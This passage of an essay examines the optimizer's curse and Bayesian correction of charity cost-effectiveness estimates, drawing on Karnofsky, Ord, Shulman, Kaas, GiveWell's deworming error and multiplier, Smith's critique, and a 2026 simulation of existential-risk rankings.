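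In this example the error does not grow with the true value or with anything the evaluator can observe. A high estimate is a sign that the error was large. This answers part of the complaint about double counting, since the evaluator is learning about the method as well as about the charity. The adjusted value stops falling once the evaluator is sure that her estimate is unreliable. Higher estimates then raise it slightly, and an estimate of 10 gives an adjusted value of 0.38. The adjusted value keeps falling, as in Karnofsky's formula, only if there is no limit to how unreliable a method can be.

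In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found a similar effect when people or firms survive by performing well. The survivors' average skill can rise at first and later fall, even though performance is just skill plus noise. A donor who funds only the options with the highest estimates may run into the same problem.

### Ord's objection to the shape of the prior

Ord agreed that donors should shrink their estimates, but he thought the right prior was often neither normal nor log-normal, especially for the mugger. He argued that the value of health programmes in poor countries isn't log-normally distributed either. Some programmes do harm, which a log-normal distribution can't represent, and some save as much money as they cost, so their good per dollar has no upper limit.

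This disagreement matters because a flat discount is sometimes correct. Karnofsky had criticised a paper by Ord for allowing a 90% chance that its argument was flawed and then discounting the argument's force by only 90%. Suppose an action is worth X if the argument for it is sound and nothing otherwise. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is sound, the action's expected value is X/10, so Bayes' rule gives the kind of discount that Karnofsky opposed. A commenter on the follow-up gave the example of a charity that says it has invented a safe HIV vaccine costing $20 a dose. The founders may be lying or badly mistaken, or the charity may be extraordinarily good, but it is unlikely to be only slightly better than average. A bell curve centred on zero gives too little weight to the chance that the charity is extraordinarily good.

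Karnofsky replied that a log-normal or normal prior was a more reasonable approximation for extinction risks than Ord thought, and that most of his own arguments didn't depend on it. He was modelling the error in an estimate of expected value, and the chance of catastrophe is a guess that could be wrong by almost any amount. This is a fair reply to someone who treats AI safety as a bet with known odds. It also applies to Ord's 10%, because the chance that an argument is sound may not stay the same as its conclusions become more extravagant.

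Other critics thought a normal prior was far too confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging" and worked on AI safety, commented on the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's August post. One of the post's charts combined a prior centred on 0 with an estimate of 10, both with a spread of 1. Under those assumptions, an estimate that high should occur about once in a trillion tries. He argued that anyone who sees one should conclude that the assumptions are wrong instead of settling on 5. His objection is weaker against the mugging calculation, where the error is so wide that an estimate of X is unsurprising.

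Carl Shulman, commenting on the follow-up, argued that a normal prior fits poorly with history. If the prior is centred on zero, a charity in the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, and a charity 100 times as good is 128 standard deviations above it. No evidence could persuade someone with this prior that such a charity exists, because a hoax would always be more likely. Yet smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution in agriculture seem to have been that good. Shulman also drew from the prior what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity could have a long and populous future, then some work has been enormously valuable, such as the search that found 90% of the largest asteroids for a few million dollars a year. Because the prior rules out anything so valuable, it implies that humanity will almost certainly die out early or never achieve much. Shulman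 found it absurd to reach that conclusion from views about charity.

Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally use a normal prior for lives saved, and said that a log-normal one was defensible. He also gave a reason for scepticism that did not depend on the choice of distribution. He thought that rough calculations would have predicted enormous value for a great many past actions, and that few of them had delivered it.

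### One claim under a log-normal prior

Adapting the analysis to a log-normal prior changes the results more than Karnofsky suggested when he called the adaptation trivial. In the earlier example, an evaluator puts an option at 1,000 times the benchmark, and the log-normal prior is centred on the benchmark with a spread of one order of magnitude.

With an error spread of one order of magnitude, the estimate gets a weight of 0.5, and the posterior median is 32 times the benchmark and the mean is 119 times. With an error spread of two orders of magnitude, the weight drops to 0.2, the median to 4 times the benchmark, and the mean to 33 times. In both cases, the mean is higher than the median by ½ × w × σ² × ln 10 orders of magnitude, where w is the weight on the estimate and σ is the error spread in orders of magnitude.

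Much of the extremely rough claim's posterior mean of 33 times the benchmark comes from the prior, so it makes a weaker case than it seems to for a donor who cares about expected value. The log-normal prior centred on the benchmark has a median of 1 and a mean of 14, so this donor already expects an option she knows nothing about to do 14 times as much good as the benchmark. The claim of 1,000 raises that expectation only to 33. If she thinks that the average option is only as good as the benchmark, she should set the prior's median at about 0.07 instead. The two posterior means then fall from 119 to 32 and from 33 to 4.

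A commenter, Guy Srinivasan, found a related mistake in Amodei's write-up, which described the error as a factor whose mean is 1 and whose logarithm is centred on 0. A log-normal error can't have both properties unless it has no spread. A reply on the blog suggested that Amodei had meant a median of 1, which is the assumption used above. If estimates are instead correct on average, most are too low and a few are much too high, so a given estimate needs less correction. With an error spread of one order of magnitude, the claim of 1,000 then gives a median of 119 and a mean of about 450. Srinivasan redid the calculation under this assumption and found that very rough estimates still seldom led to large adjusted values.

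With a constant error spread, bigger claims always lead to bigger adjusted values under a log-normal prior. To get Karnofsky's fall, the error has to grow on the logarithmic scale too, so that a claim of 10 has an error spread of one order of magnitude, a claim of 1,000 has three, and a claim of one million has six:

| Claim, in multiples of the benchmark | Error spread, in orders of magnitude | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
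|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1.5 | 19 |

The median falls toward 1, much as Karnofsky described. The mean peaks at about 22, for claims of around 500 times the benchmark, and then falls slowly toward 14, the mean of the prior. Under either kind of prior, a sufficiently extreme claim leaves the donor's expectation where it was beforehand. In Karnofsky's example that expectation was zero, which is why the mugger's offer looked worthless.

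### The same claim under a power law

Ord and Shulman both thought that even a log-normal prior made extreme successes too rare. Very high values are much more common under a power law, in which the density of true values falls as 1/x^k above some minimum, called the floor.

Suppose an evaluator claims a value m orders of magnitude above the benchmark, with a normal error spread of σ orders of magnitude. Write y for the true value on the same scale. On this scale the power law falls as 10 to the power −(k−1)y. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the error curve:

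10^(−(k−1)y) × exp(−(y − m)²/2σ²)

Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal curve with the same spread σ, but centred on

m − σ²(k − 1) ln 10

As long as this centre is well above the floor, the posterior median is therefore lower than the claim by σ²(k − 1) ln 10 orders of magnitude. This discount does not depend on m, the size of the claim. With k = 2 and an error spread of one order of magnitude, it is 2.3 orders, or a factor of 200, whether someone claims a million times the benchmark or a trillion. The discount for the posterior mean is smaller, at σ²(k − 1.5) ln 10 orders, or a factor of 14 in this case.

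A log-normal prior removes a fixed share of the claim's orders of magnitude, so it discounts larger claims by a larger factor. The table compares the two priors when the error spread is one order of magnitude. The log-normal prior is the one used above, and the power law has k = 2 and a floor at the benchmark.

| Claim | Log-normal: median | Log-normal: mean | Power law: median | Power law: mean |
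|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 119 | 10 | 93 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3,800 | 5,000 | 71,000 |
| 1 billion | 32,000 | 119,000 | 5 million | 71 million |

For the claim of 1,000, the power law gives slightly lower figures than the log-normal, even though it is supposed to be the more generous prior. It makes extreme values more likely, but it also puts most options close to the floor. It gives much higher figures only when the claim is very large compared with its error.

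The choice between these priors matters a great deal for the largest claims about AI safety. On Greaves and MacAskill's main figure, AI safety does about 40 trillion times as much good per dollar as bed nets. With nets as the benchmark, an option has about a 2 in 10⁴² chance of being that good under the log-normal prior above, and a one in 40 trillion chance under the power law. Someone who adopts the log-normal prior has all but ruled out the claim before looking at any argument about AI. Dickens calculated results under both kinds of prior in his models for choosing causes, as he explained in a discussion of *On Priors* (2016).

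A power-law prior gives little help if the error is large, because the discount grows with the square of the error spread. At 1.7 orders of magnitude, the illustrative figure for AI safety, the formula with k = 2 lowers the median by a factor of about 4.5 million and the mean by about 2,000. A claim of 40 trillion would still be huge after this discount, but a claim of a few thousand would end up near the prior's minimum.

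In the simulations for titotal's March 2026 follow-up, the gap between the top charity's estimated and true value shrank as the distribution of true values was given heavier tails, until the two matched fairly well. Skewing the distribution to the right made little difference. When the tails are very heavy, the best charity is usually so far ahead of the second best that ordinary errors can't change the order. But titotal assumed normally distributed errors whose typical size, in lives saved, was the same for every charity. An error of 200 lives hardly matters for a charity that saves 10,000. If the evaluator may instead be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the possible error grows with the charity's true value, and even an outlier's estimate needs a discount.

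Which kind of error is more realistic depends on how the estimate was made. In a trial, averaging over more people reduces the error in the measured effect, and the error doesn't automatically grow with the size of the effect. When an estimate is made by multiplying guesses, their errors multiply too. The AI safety estimate is made this way, so titotal's result should not be used to exempt it from correction.

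Karnofsky suspected that most power laws would support his conclusions too. He thought the crucial question was whether the prior chance of achieving at least X falls faster than X rises. He said he had not proved this, but it is the right test for a power law with his kind of error. The chance of achieving at least X falls as 1/X to the power k − 1, which is faster than X rises when k is above 2. If every claim has the same chance of being worth nothing, a huge claim hardly helps to tell one modest value from another. When k is above 2, the adjusted mean returns to the prior mean as claims grow. When k is below 2, the prior has no finite mean, and the adjusted mean keeps growing roughly in proportion to X to the power 2 − k.

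If errors multiply the true value by a factor of a fixed typical size, there is no such threshold, and a claim ten times as large leads to an adjusted value ten times as large for any k. So whether the mugger succeeds depends on how the error behaves as well as on the tails of the prior. A donor has little evidence about either for claims far outside the range people have checked.

### Whether the argument defeats extinction-risk charities

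The most detailed reply was Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). It argued that Karnofsky's model turns existential risk charities from good choices into bad ones only if the prior is extreme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit with an obvious interest in the answer, paid for the work.

Kaas treated the estimate for an extinction-risk charity as either right or worthless. One earlier estimate put AI risk research at eight present-day lives saved per dollar, and he assumed that international aid saved a life for $1,000. On those figures, aid saves more lives per dollar only if the chance that the AI estimate is right is below about one in 10,000, even without counting future generations. For a cautious comparison, he used the search for asteroids, which cost about $100 million and, by his rough figures,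 ruled out a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over a century. Each $10,000 therefore saved one expected life, plus a ten-billionth of humanity's future. To prefer aid, a donor would have to value the whole future at less than about ten times the lives of everyone now alive.

The asteroid figures are much better supported than the AI figure of eight lives per dollar, because astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth. The reliability of numbers like the AI figure is exactly what is in question. Kaas's two-way model also leaves out the most likely mistake, that the research does some good but far less than claimed. Adding a large probability of small benefits may change the expected value very little, but the estimate must then meet a much stricter condition to be "right".

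Kaas also tried a power law with k = 2.5 for the number of lives that $1 million could save, with a minimum of 10. Under this prior, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. He argued that evidence can overcome such odds. Almost all of the million are obviously not trying to do as much good as possible, so a donor can discard them quickly. Similarly, someone who meets a friend abroad soon becomes sure who it is, although the odds against meeting that person were billions to one.

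The example of the friend shows that a low prior is no reason to ignore strong evidence. But a face provides a great deal of evidence, and the person can answer questions. An AI safety donor has arguments and some research results, but no record of catastrophes prevented. It is easier to discard the charities with no serious plan. Doing so might raise the odds by a factor of 1,000 or more, but the donor would still have to judge which of the remaining plans work.

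He also objected to shrinking estimates that already include some scepticism. If an evaluator has ignored arguments that seemed too good to be true, shrinking her result afterwards counts part of the prior twice. GiveWell later raised a similar concern about its own models. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that GiveWell prefers to make sceptical adjustments to individual inputs. Since most of those inputs already reflect what GiveWell believes after weighing the evidence, a further penalty for uncertainty would correct too far.

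Kaas also questioned Karnofsky's appeal to past failures. If a project claims a 10% chance of achieving something enormous, a few failures by similar projects are to be expected and lower its odds only moderately. The right reduction depends on how many such projects there have been, which neither Kaas nor Karnofsky had counted.

In the comments, Karnofsky agreed with the title of the post. He wrote that a possible benefit of vast size neither rules out a charity nor shows that it is a good choice. He thought that Bayesian adjustment defeats only those extinction-risk charities that rely on the size of the stakes and make no strong argument that they can affect the outcome. Yudkowsky had similarly advised people in 2011 not to argue from small probabilities of large impacts. He supported AI safety because he thought that both the danger and the chance of doing something about it were considerable.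 The two sides were close on that narrower point, but they still disagreed about how strong the arguments for particular organisations were, which shrinkage could not settle.

Karnofsky doubted that donors could apply his formula reliably. A prior needs a reference class, and he thought that his intuition drew on far more experience than he could write down. Writing down only the part he could justify might make his judgment worse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) goes further and rejects the attempt to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. Karnofsky acknowledged that intuition can become an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. If a formula has a bad prior, other people can at least see it and challenge it.

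### Planning for a mugging

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) is a dialogue between Pascal, who maximises expected value and has just lost his wallet to a mugger, and his friend Arnauld. The mugger had asked Pascal how likely his story was to be true, then offered enough days of happy life to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile at those odds. Arnauld suggests that before the next mugging, Pascal should plan for his own mistakes in judging such tiny probabilities.

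In a simple version of Pascal's mugging, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ probability. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random, so whichever he guesses, the average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger offers a reward whose expected value, according to Pascal's guess, is 1.5 times that of the wallet. If he guesses the higher probability, the offer is actually worth 0.75 wallets, and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger must promise a reward 10,000 times as large, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to hand over his wallet only to muggers who seem especially dishonest to him.

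The result is ordinary shrinkage, even though it looks absurd. Shrinkage moves surprisingly low estimates up toward the prior as well as moving surprisingly high ones down, so allowing for error doesn't always make a donor more cautious. If she expected AI safety projects to have a one in a million chance of success and hears that one has a one in a trillion chance, she should raise that figure before multiplying it by the stakes.

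Russell then gives Pascal a more realistic model. The prior for the mugger's honesty is in effect log-normal, centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a spread of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's error has a spread of three. Arnauld says that an estimate of 10⁻¹² should be cut by a factor of 225, enough to defeat an offer that appears to be worth 100 wallets, but the model as stated does not give this figure. The posterior median is about 590 times lower than the estimate, but the posterior mean is about 2.6 times the estimate, because the remaining uncertainty covers so many orders of magnitude. Pascal maximises expected value, so he should use the mean, which makes the offer more attractive after the correction. The correction would bring the mean below his estimate only if that estimate were above about 4 × 10⁻¹².

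The arithmetic doesn't change Russell's main conclusion. The discount for a given estimate is always finite, so a mugger who can promise any amount can always promise enough to outweigh it. Karnofsky's mugger can't, because each increase in his offer also increases the error in its estimated value. In Russell's model, the error concerns only the mugger's honesty and stays the same size whatever he promises. Pascal could still justify refusing if he thought the probability of a promise being true fell faster than the promise grew. He would need evidence for this, though, not just a wish to keep his wallet.

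## Deworming: correcting an estimate in practice

Karnofsky invented the priors and errors in his examples, but deworming (giving children drugs that kill parasitic worms) is a real case. GiveWell checked a very high estimate, found that it was badly wrong, and then had to decide how much to trust the evidence that replaced it.

In 2006 the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two partners published a handbook called *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, or DCP2. It estimated that treating soil-transmitted worms cost $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. At that cost, deworming ranked second among all the health measures in the handbook. By these estimates, a dollar spent on deworming bought as much health as $34 spent on family planning.

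GiveWell's *Cost-effectiveness estimates* reported in March 2010 that Giving What We Can had made deworming its top priority, apparently because of figures like this one. The post also noted that published sources disagreed. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, who ran the best-known deworming trial, had estimated $280 per DALY for the same kind of treatment, about 80 times the handbook's estimate.

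Crouch defended the handbook's figures in the comments that August. He argued that uncertainty counts against deworming only if donors dislike risk or the estimates tend to be too optimistic, and he thought they tended to be too pessimistic. He wrote that if deworming had a 10% chance of being a twentieth as good as stated and a 1% chance of being 20 times as good, its expected value would be twice the published figure. If the published figure is right the rest of the time, the expected value is about 1.1 times that figure.

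Karnofsky replied that errors matter even if they are symmetrical. He guessed that errors and real differences explained about equal shares of the variation between published estimates. That implies a weight w of 0.5, which shrinks a fivefold gap between two programmes to about 2.2-fold. Crouch agreed that the highest estimates were probably too high. But he thought that causes within global health differed by four orders of magnitude and charities working on the same cause by only one, so the choice of cause still mattered most. Neither had yet seen the calculation behind the $3.41.

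### Five errors in a spreadsheet

GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet in 2011, after months of correspondence with six scholars. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* lists five errors. Correcting them raised the estimated cost from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times as much. The scholars behind the estimate confirmed the main errors.

Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from preventing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, although only about 5% do, which overstated the number of cases 20-fold. It also applied a number of cases per million children to a group of 209,000, which overstated the number about fivefold again. Finally, it gave the impairment a severity of 0.463 instead of 0.024, on a scale where death is 1, because an official table had swapped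 the severities of two symptoms. Together these mistakes overstated the benefit from this symptom about 1,850-fold. Correcting them reduced the estimated total benefit by a smaller factor because deworming also prevents other symptoms.

The other two errors concerned whipworm, and correcting them made deworming look better. GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* shows how much the result moved along the way:

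| Version of the calculation | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| Only the severity of the roundworm symptom corrected | $23.92 |
| Four of the five errors corrected | $529 |
| All five corrected | $326 |
| Lifelong effects added | $138 |
| Separate estimate by a GiveWell volunteer, with lower drug costs | $83 |

GiveWell thought that the corrected handbook figure was too harsh and preferred the volunteer's approach. Even his estimate was 24 times the published cost.

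A comparison with official statistics could have exposed the problem. The spreadsheet implied that Latin American children aged 5 to 14 lost about 11.2 million years of healthy life annually to this one symptom. The official figure for all roundworm symptoms in that group was 31,000. Nobody seems to have noticed for five years, although the chapter had 18 authors and many people cited the number. GiveWell suspected that few experts on worms had the time or spreadsheet skills to check it. It added that a badly wrong calculation eventually produces strange results in most fields, but people in aid can use a wrong figure indefinitely without finding out.

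The handbook could have contained errors of this size in either direction. If an error had made a programme look 96 times worse than it was, the programme would have landed near the bottom of the list and no charity would have built a campaign on it. GiveWell similarly said in the comments that it expects more extreme estimates to contain larger errors. But this case can't show how common such errors were in the handbook, since GiveWell chose the estimate partly because it looked suspicious and did not examine the others in the same depth.

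Nick Beckstead, a commenter on the post, guessed that another highly rated estimate in the handbook had a 70% chance of being within a factor of 10 of the right answer, and a 90% chance of being within a factor of 100, counting only simple calculation errors. GiveWell replied that 69% of the handbook's estimates lay within a factor of 10 of their average, and more than 97% within a factor of 100. On Beckstead's odds, simple mistakes could explain all the differences between programmes, and the right weight on any estimate would be close to zero. This somewhat overstates the problem, because his odds were for highly rated estimates, which should contain larger errors than typical ones.

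After this episode, GiveWell decided to rely less on formal estimates, while Crouch thought that funders should pay for more of them, since a little checking had improved this one so much. Shulman pointed out that the main grant for the handbook, $3.5 million, was small compared with the billions spent on aid. He suggested paying independent teams to challenge the estimates, starting with the highest-rated programmes. The optimizer's curse predicts the largest overestimates among those programmes.

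### One trial and a multiplier of 0.13

GiveWell continued to recommend deworming charities, but mainly because treated children might earn more as adults. A 2013 post on GiveWell's blog noted that this made cash transfers the natural comparison, and that deworming was not clearly better.

Follow-ups to Miguel and Kremer's trial in Kenyan schools suggest that deworming raised adult income by about 10%. GiveWell applies a replicability adjustment, multiplying this effect by 0.13 to get a gain of 1.3%. It makes such a large cut because no other study has reproduced the result, and because 10% seems implausibly high when deworming had little effect on things that might raise earnings, such as years of schooling.

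A GiveWell researcher set out one way to derive such a multiplier in a 2018 document, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*. The researcher considered three ways deworming might raise income: better cognition, more schooling and weight gain. For each, they built a prior for the effect on income, using short-term studies for cognition and weight gain, and a long-run follow-up to the Kenyan trial for years of schooling. They then updated each prior on the measured incomes, which at the time showed a gain of about 14%, with a 90% range of 4.5% to 23%.

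For cognition, the short-term studies implied an effect on income between −3.5% and 3.7%. If both ranges describe normal distributions, the prior has a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and the income result has a standard error of about 5.7 points. The weight on the income result is then 1/(1 + (5.7/2.2)²), or about 0.13, and the posterior mean is about 1.9%. The document gives 2%, which is 14% of the measured effect.

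The same method gave 16% for schooling and 4% for weight gain. The researcher chose 16%, the highest of the three, because deworming needs only one of these routes to work. This could be too low, since the effects add up if several routes work at once, or too high, since the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually an overestimate. The researcher gave little weight to the possibility of an unknown biological mechanism, but a colleague disagreed, pointing out that drugs have often saved lives before anyone understood how they worked.

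GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020) concludes that every method of setting the multiplier has serious limitations. It gives 0.05 to 0.30 as the reasonable range and about 0.13 as the recommendation for 2019. The choice of multiplier within that range can decide whether a programme gets funded. GiveWell had estimated that deworming in most of the Nigerian states it supported was 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and its funding threshold was 10 times. If nearly all the benefit comes from income, a programme rated at 13 times would fall to 5 times with a multiplier of 0.05 and rise to 30 times with 0.30.

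GiveWell makes a further deduction because today's programmes treat children with fewer worms than those in the Kenyan trial, whose infections it says were extraordinarily heavy, partly because of an El Niño event. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* objected that GiveWell's model still assumed 40 years of undiminished income gains, although the follow-ups suggested that the gains faded. *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* made a further cut of 10%, after giving equal weight to the possibility that the apparent decline was noise.

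Despite so much doubt, deworming remained attractive because it cost so little. GiveWell argued in 2015 that there was a good case for funding it even for someone who seriously doubted the evidence. The argument for AI safety is similar in that a very large possible benefit makes up for a low chance of success. But researchers had measured deworming's large benefit once, and the doubt was whether that measurement was right and would hold elsewhere.

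GiveWell still used a multiplier of 0.13 in December 2023, and it did not update its cost-effectiveness analysis when it recommended another $1.4 million for deworming in May 2025. By then, it no longer considered deworming a high priority and planned to leave most programmes (GiveWell, 2025). New measurements showed that the share of Kenyan children with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from about 32% to 6%, and the grants took a lot of staff time for the money involved. GiveWell could decide for these reasons without first settling the right multiplier.

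### Why GiveWell has no general formula

In 2022 GiveWell held a contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness models and received 49 entries. Noah Haber shared first prize for an essay on the optimizer's curse. He argued that GiveWell was probably giving too much to programmes with uncertain estimates, and that this reduces the total good done, which matters even to a donor who doesn't mind risk. He proposed giving every input a probability distribution, simulating the results many times, and ranking programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th.

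GiveWell admitted that it had no rule for penalising uncertain programmes, only case-by-case adjustments like the one for deworming. A year later it decided against Haber's rule, mainly because it thought it had already been sceptical enough in setting its inputs. But it agreed to publish more ranges, like the one for its Congo nets grant.

Ranking by the 20th percentile can also correct too little. In titotal's model, the prior is centred on zero with a spread of 100 lives. Suppose a speculative charity has an estimate of 500 lives with an error spread of 200, and a grounded one has an estimate of 250 with an error spread of 50. The 20th percentiles are about 332 and 208, so Haber's rule ranks the speculative charity first. But the posterior means are 100 and 200, so the grounded charity is the better choice. The rule fails here because a fixed percentile reflects the error in each estimate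 but not what the donor knew beforehand.

Simulation can even make a programme look better. A commenter on GiveWell's contest results imagined text-message reminders worth $2 each that cost either $0.10 or $1 to send. Dividing the benefit by the average cost gives a return of 3.6 times. Averaging the returns at each cost gives 11 times, because the return at $0.10 is 20 times. If the cost could be anything between a tenth of a cent and $1, the average return is about 13.8 times. The result depends heavily on the lowest cost the modeller allows.

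GiveWell adjusts each input by an amount that depends on the evidence for it. It accepts the measured effect of seasonal malaria drugs almost unchanged, because several good trials agree. It multiplies the effect of vitamin A supplements by 0.74 and that of deworming by 0.13. Its staff find it easier to judge whether a pill could raise wages by 10% than whether a programme could be 30 times as good as cash. Adjusting inputs separately can be fully Bayesian, because if the inputs are independent and each adjusted figure is a correct posterior mean, their product is the posterior mean of the whole.

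*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, another contest entry, co-written by Tanae Rao, argued for explicitly adjusting the final estimates instead. GiveWell accepted that it could remove its own adjustments and shrink the final figure toward a prior for each programme, and said it would prefer this to using a fixed percentile. But it would then have no best guess of deworming's effect on income, and staff would be more likely to miss a bad assumption.

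Analysts can forget to correct an input, and GiveWell found cases where it had. Its model reduced the estimated benefit of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad to account for insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The difference came from averaging very noisy test results country by country, and it may have steered money away from Chad. The model also assumed that rotavirus caused 2% of deaths from diarrhoea among young children in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in one Nigerian state, even though a trial in India had found that the rotavirus vaccine cut severe cases of stomach illness by 54%. For insecticide resistance, GiveWell suggested moving each country's figure toward a regional average, which is shrinkage applied to an input.

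GiveWell concedes that it can't tell whether its method or Haber's is more accurate, because it rarely observes the true value of anything it adjusts. Its multiplier for deworming could be too low or too high.

### Christian Smith's objection

Christian Smith was in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his two and a half years there. In a 2019 essay on Coverage Critic, he agreed that Bayesian correction works for an organisation with plenty of records of what it expected from past projects and what they achieved. Donors choosing between causes seldom have such records, and without them a donor makes up the prior. Few programmes have had their effects rigorously measured, and many causes are too new to have a history.

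Smith called this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a neat method that needs something nobody has. To show how such numbers arise, he tried to estimate the chance that anyone will build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime. He began with one in 10,000, changed it to one in 100, then compromised on one in 1,000. Putting that figure into a formula makes it look as solid as the odds of a coin toss. He also thought it odd that Karnofsky described his intuition as a prior but said that explicit calculations were rarely reasonable. Anyone who can describe a prior can calculate with it, and Smith thought that someone who can't is just using careful judgment.

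He suggested favouring options that look good under several different models, though he offered no replacement formula. He gave bed nets as an example. Trials show that nets prevent deaths, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and separate studies support each step from insecticide to fewer bites to fewer infections. He also recommended funding work with quick, measurable results, partly so that donors learn when to trust their estimates. Donors could also study a subject until their guesses about it become less vague, and could strengthen society's general ability to handle unforeseen problems. His advice is close to what GiveWell said in 2011, when it compared its work to investigative journalism.

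In the forum discussion of his essay, Smith gave an example of a decision he would change. Some charities treat whole populations in places where almost all worm infections are light, and light infections seldom cause noticeable symptoms. GiveWell estimated the benefit by extrapolating from the Kenyan trial, where infections were much heavier, and applying a series of discounts. Smith didn't believe anyone could do this reliably. He thought a donor who simply asked experts about treating light infections would choose a different health programme.

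The usual reply is that everyone who makes a choice uses some prior, whether or not they write it down. Smith quotes a version from Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, who wrote that people have to turn all their uncertainty into a probability to act. For example, a deworming programme that GiveWell rates at 13 times cash with a multiplier of 0.13 would be worth 100 times cash if the income result were exactly right. A donor who rejects it for a programme reliably worth 10 times cash is acting as if the multiplier should be below 0.10.

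But that choice shows only that her multiplier is below 0.10, and many priors would lead to the same decision. Smith accepted that people can always specify a prior, but he worried that in many situations nobody can defend one prior over another, so calculating with one may lead to worse choices than gathering information and thinking critically. He pointed to venture capitalists, who have a lot of money at stake and, in his impression, rarely make Bayesian calculations. But investors can improve their instincts without a formula because they eventually learn which companies failed. Donors to AI safety may never learn whether a grant prevented a catastrophe.

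He acknowledged that his alternatives do not remove the curse either. A donor who consults five models or ten experts still chooses the option that looks best, and the estimate for that option is still likely to be too high. More models or experts help if their errors are independent. Writing down a multiplier at least lets other people dispute it, as GiveWell's critics did.

### Causes without trials

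Smith thought the optimizer's curse was a smaller problem for GiveWell than for many other causes popular with effective altruists. He had hoped the essay would also show, without saying much about AI, why it was unreasonable to expect a decent chance of human-level AI in the near future. AI has advanced so quickly since 2019 that this example now counts against him, and it shows that people who distrust vague probabilities can still misjudge what those probabilities describe.

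An evaluator of AI safety can do some of what GiveWell did for deworming without running a trial. They can publish every input, find out which one affects the result most, and check it against other sources. The student who used the wrong forecast in a career estimate learned of the mistake because the model was public and one of the forecasters read it. That mistake had made AI safety look worse, so checking an estimate can also raise it.

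The multiplier of 0.13 does not apply to AI safety. It corrects a measured effect on income, and the researcher who derived a similar figure could use other measurements of the same treatment, such as test scores and years of schooling. An evaluator of AI safety would have to apply the multiplier to a guess, and whoever made the guess may already have lowered it to account for their doubts.

The size of the DCP2 error doesn't show how much to correct Greaves and MacAskill's estimate either. Dividing their restricted figure of 4,000 times bed nets by 96 would leave about 42 times, and multiplying that by 0.13 would leave about 5. But GiveWell could find and measure the handbook's mistakes because they came from misreading existing data, and no such data underlies Greaves and MacAskill's figure for what $1 billion of safety work achieves.

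Smith's advice to favour work with quick feedback applies only partly to AI safety. Donors can find out whether a safety technique works on current AI systems and whether companies adopt it, which helps them estimate the share of the risk that a dollar removes. They learn little from this about how many future lives are at stake, the input that varies by ten orders of magnitude across Greaves and MacAskill's three figures.

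## A 2026 simulation of ranking threats to humanity

People who work on existential risk often list several threats, guess how likely each is to destroy humanity, and focus on those at the top. Ord did this for ten threats in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The optimizer's curse applies to such lists as much as to lists of charities. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how strong the effect might be. In the main version, the simulated evaluator typically overestimated the top threat's probability by a factor of about 60,000.

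The simulation covers only the probability of catastrophe, the first of the three factors in the estimate for AI safety. A commenter called simon pointed out that a donor also needs to estimate what an extra dollar would change, which has its own errors. But any error in the probability carries over in full to the estimate of good per dollar.

### How the model works

An imaginary evaluator considers 100 threats. This is more than Ord published, because titotal also counts threats that people dismissed after a rough calculation, such as runaway nanomachines. A different calculation might have put one of those on the list.

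The simulation draws each threat's true probability from a power law with k = 2 and a floor of one in ten million. Each time the probability rises tenfold, the share of threats at least that probable falls tenfold. Half of the threats therefore have a probability less than twice the floor, and nine in ten have a probability less than ten times the floor. The most dangerous of the hundred threats typically has a probability of about one in 70,000.

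A power law whose density has exponent k has exponent k − 1 for the chance of exceeding a given size, as Corral and González (2018) point out in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*. The sampling formula printed in titotal's post, floor × (1 − u)^(−1/k) with u a random number between 0 and 1, uses k where it should use k − 1, so with k = 2 it would produce a density exponent of 3. The reported results, such as a gap of more than a hundredfold between the most and least dangerous threats, fit k = 2, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

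The evaluator then estimates each probability, and each estimate is off by a random factor of 10 raised to a normally distributed power with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two. About 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The simulation cuts any estimate above 100% to 100%. The standard deviation comes from the spread of answers in expert surveys, which can be very wide. In one survey described in titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

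Finally, the evaluator picks the threat with the highest estimate. In one run, that threat had an estimate of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the top threat usually looked like a one in 100 risk but was closer to one in a million.

### Changing the settings

titotal varied the settings one at a time to see how much the result depended on them:

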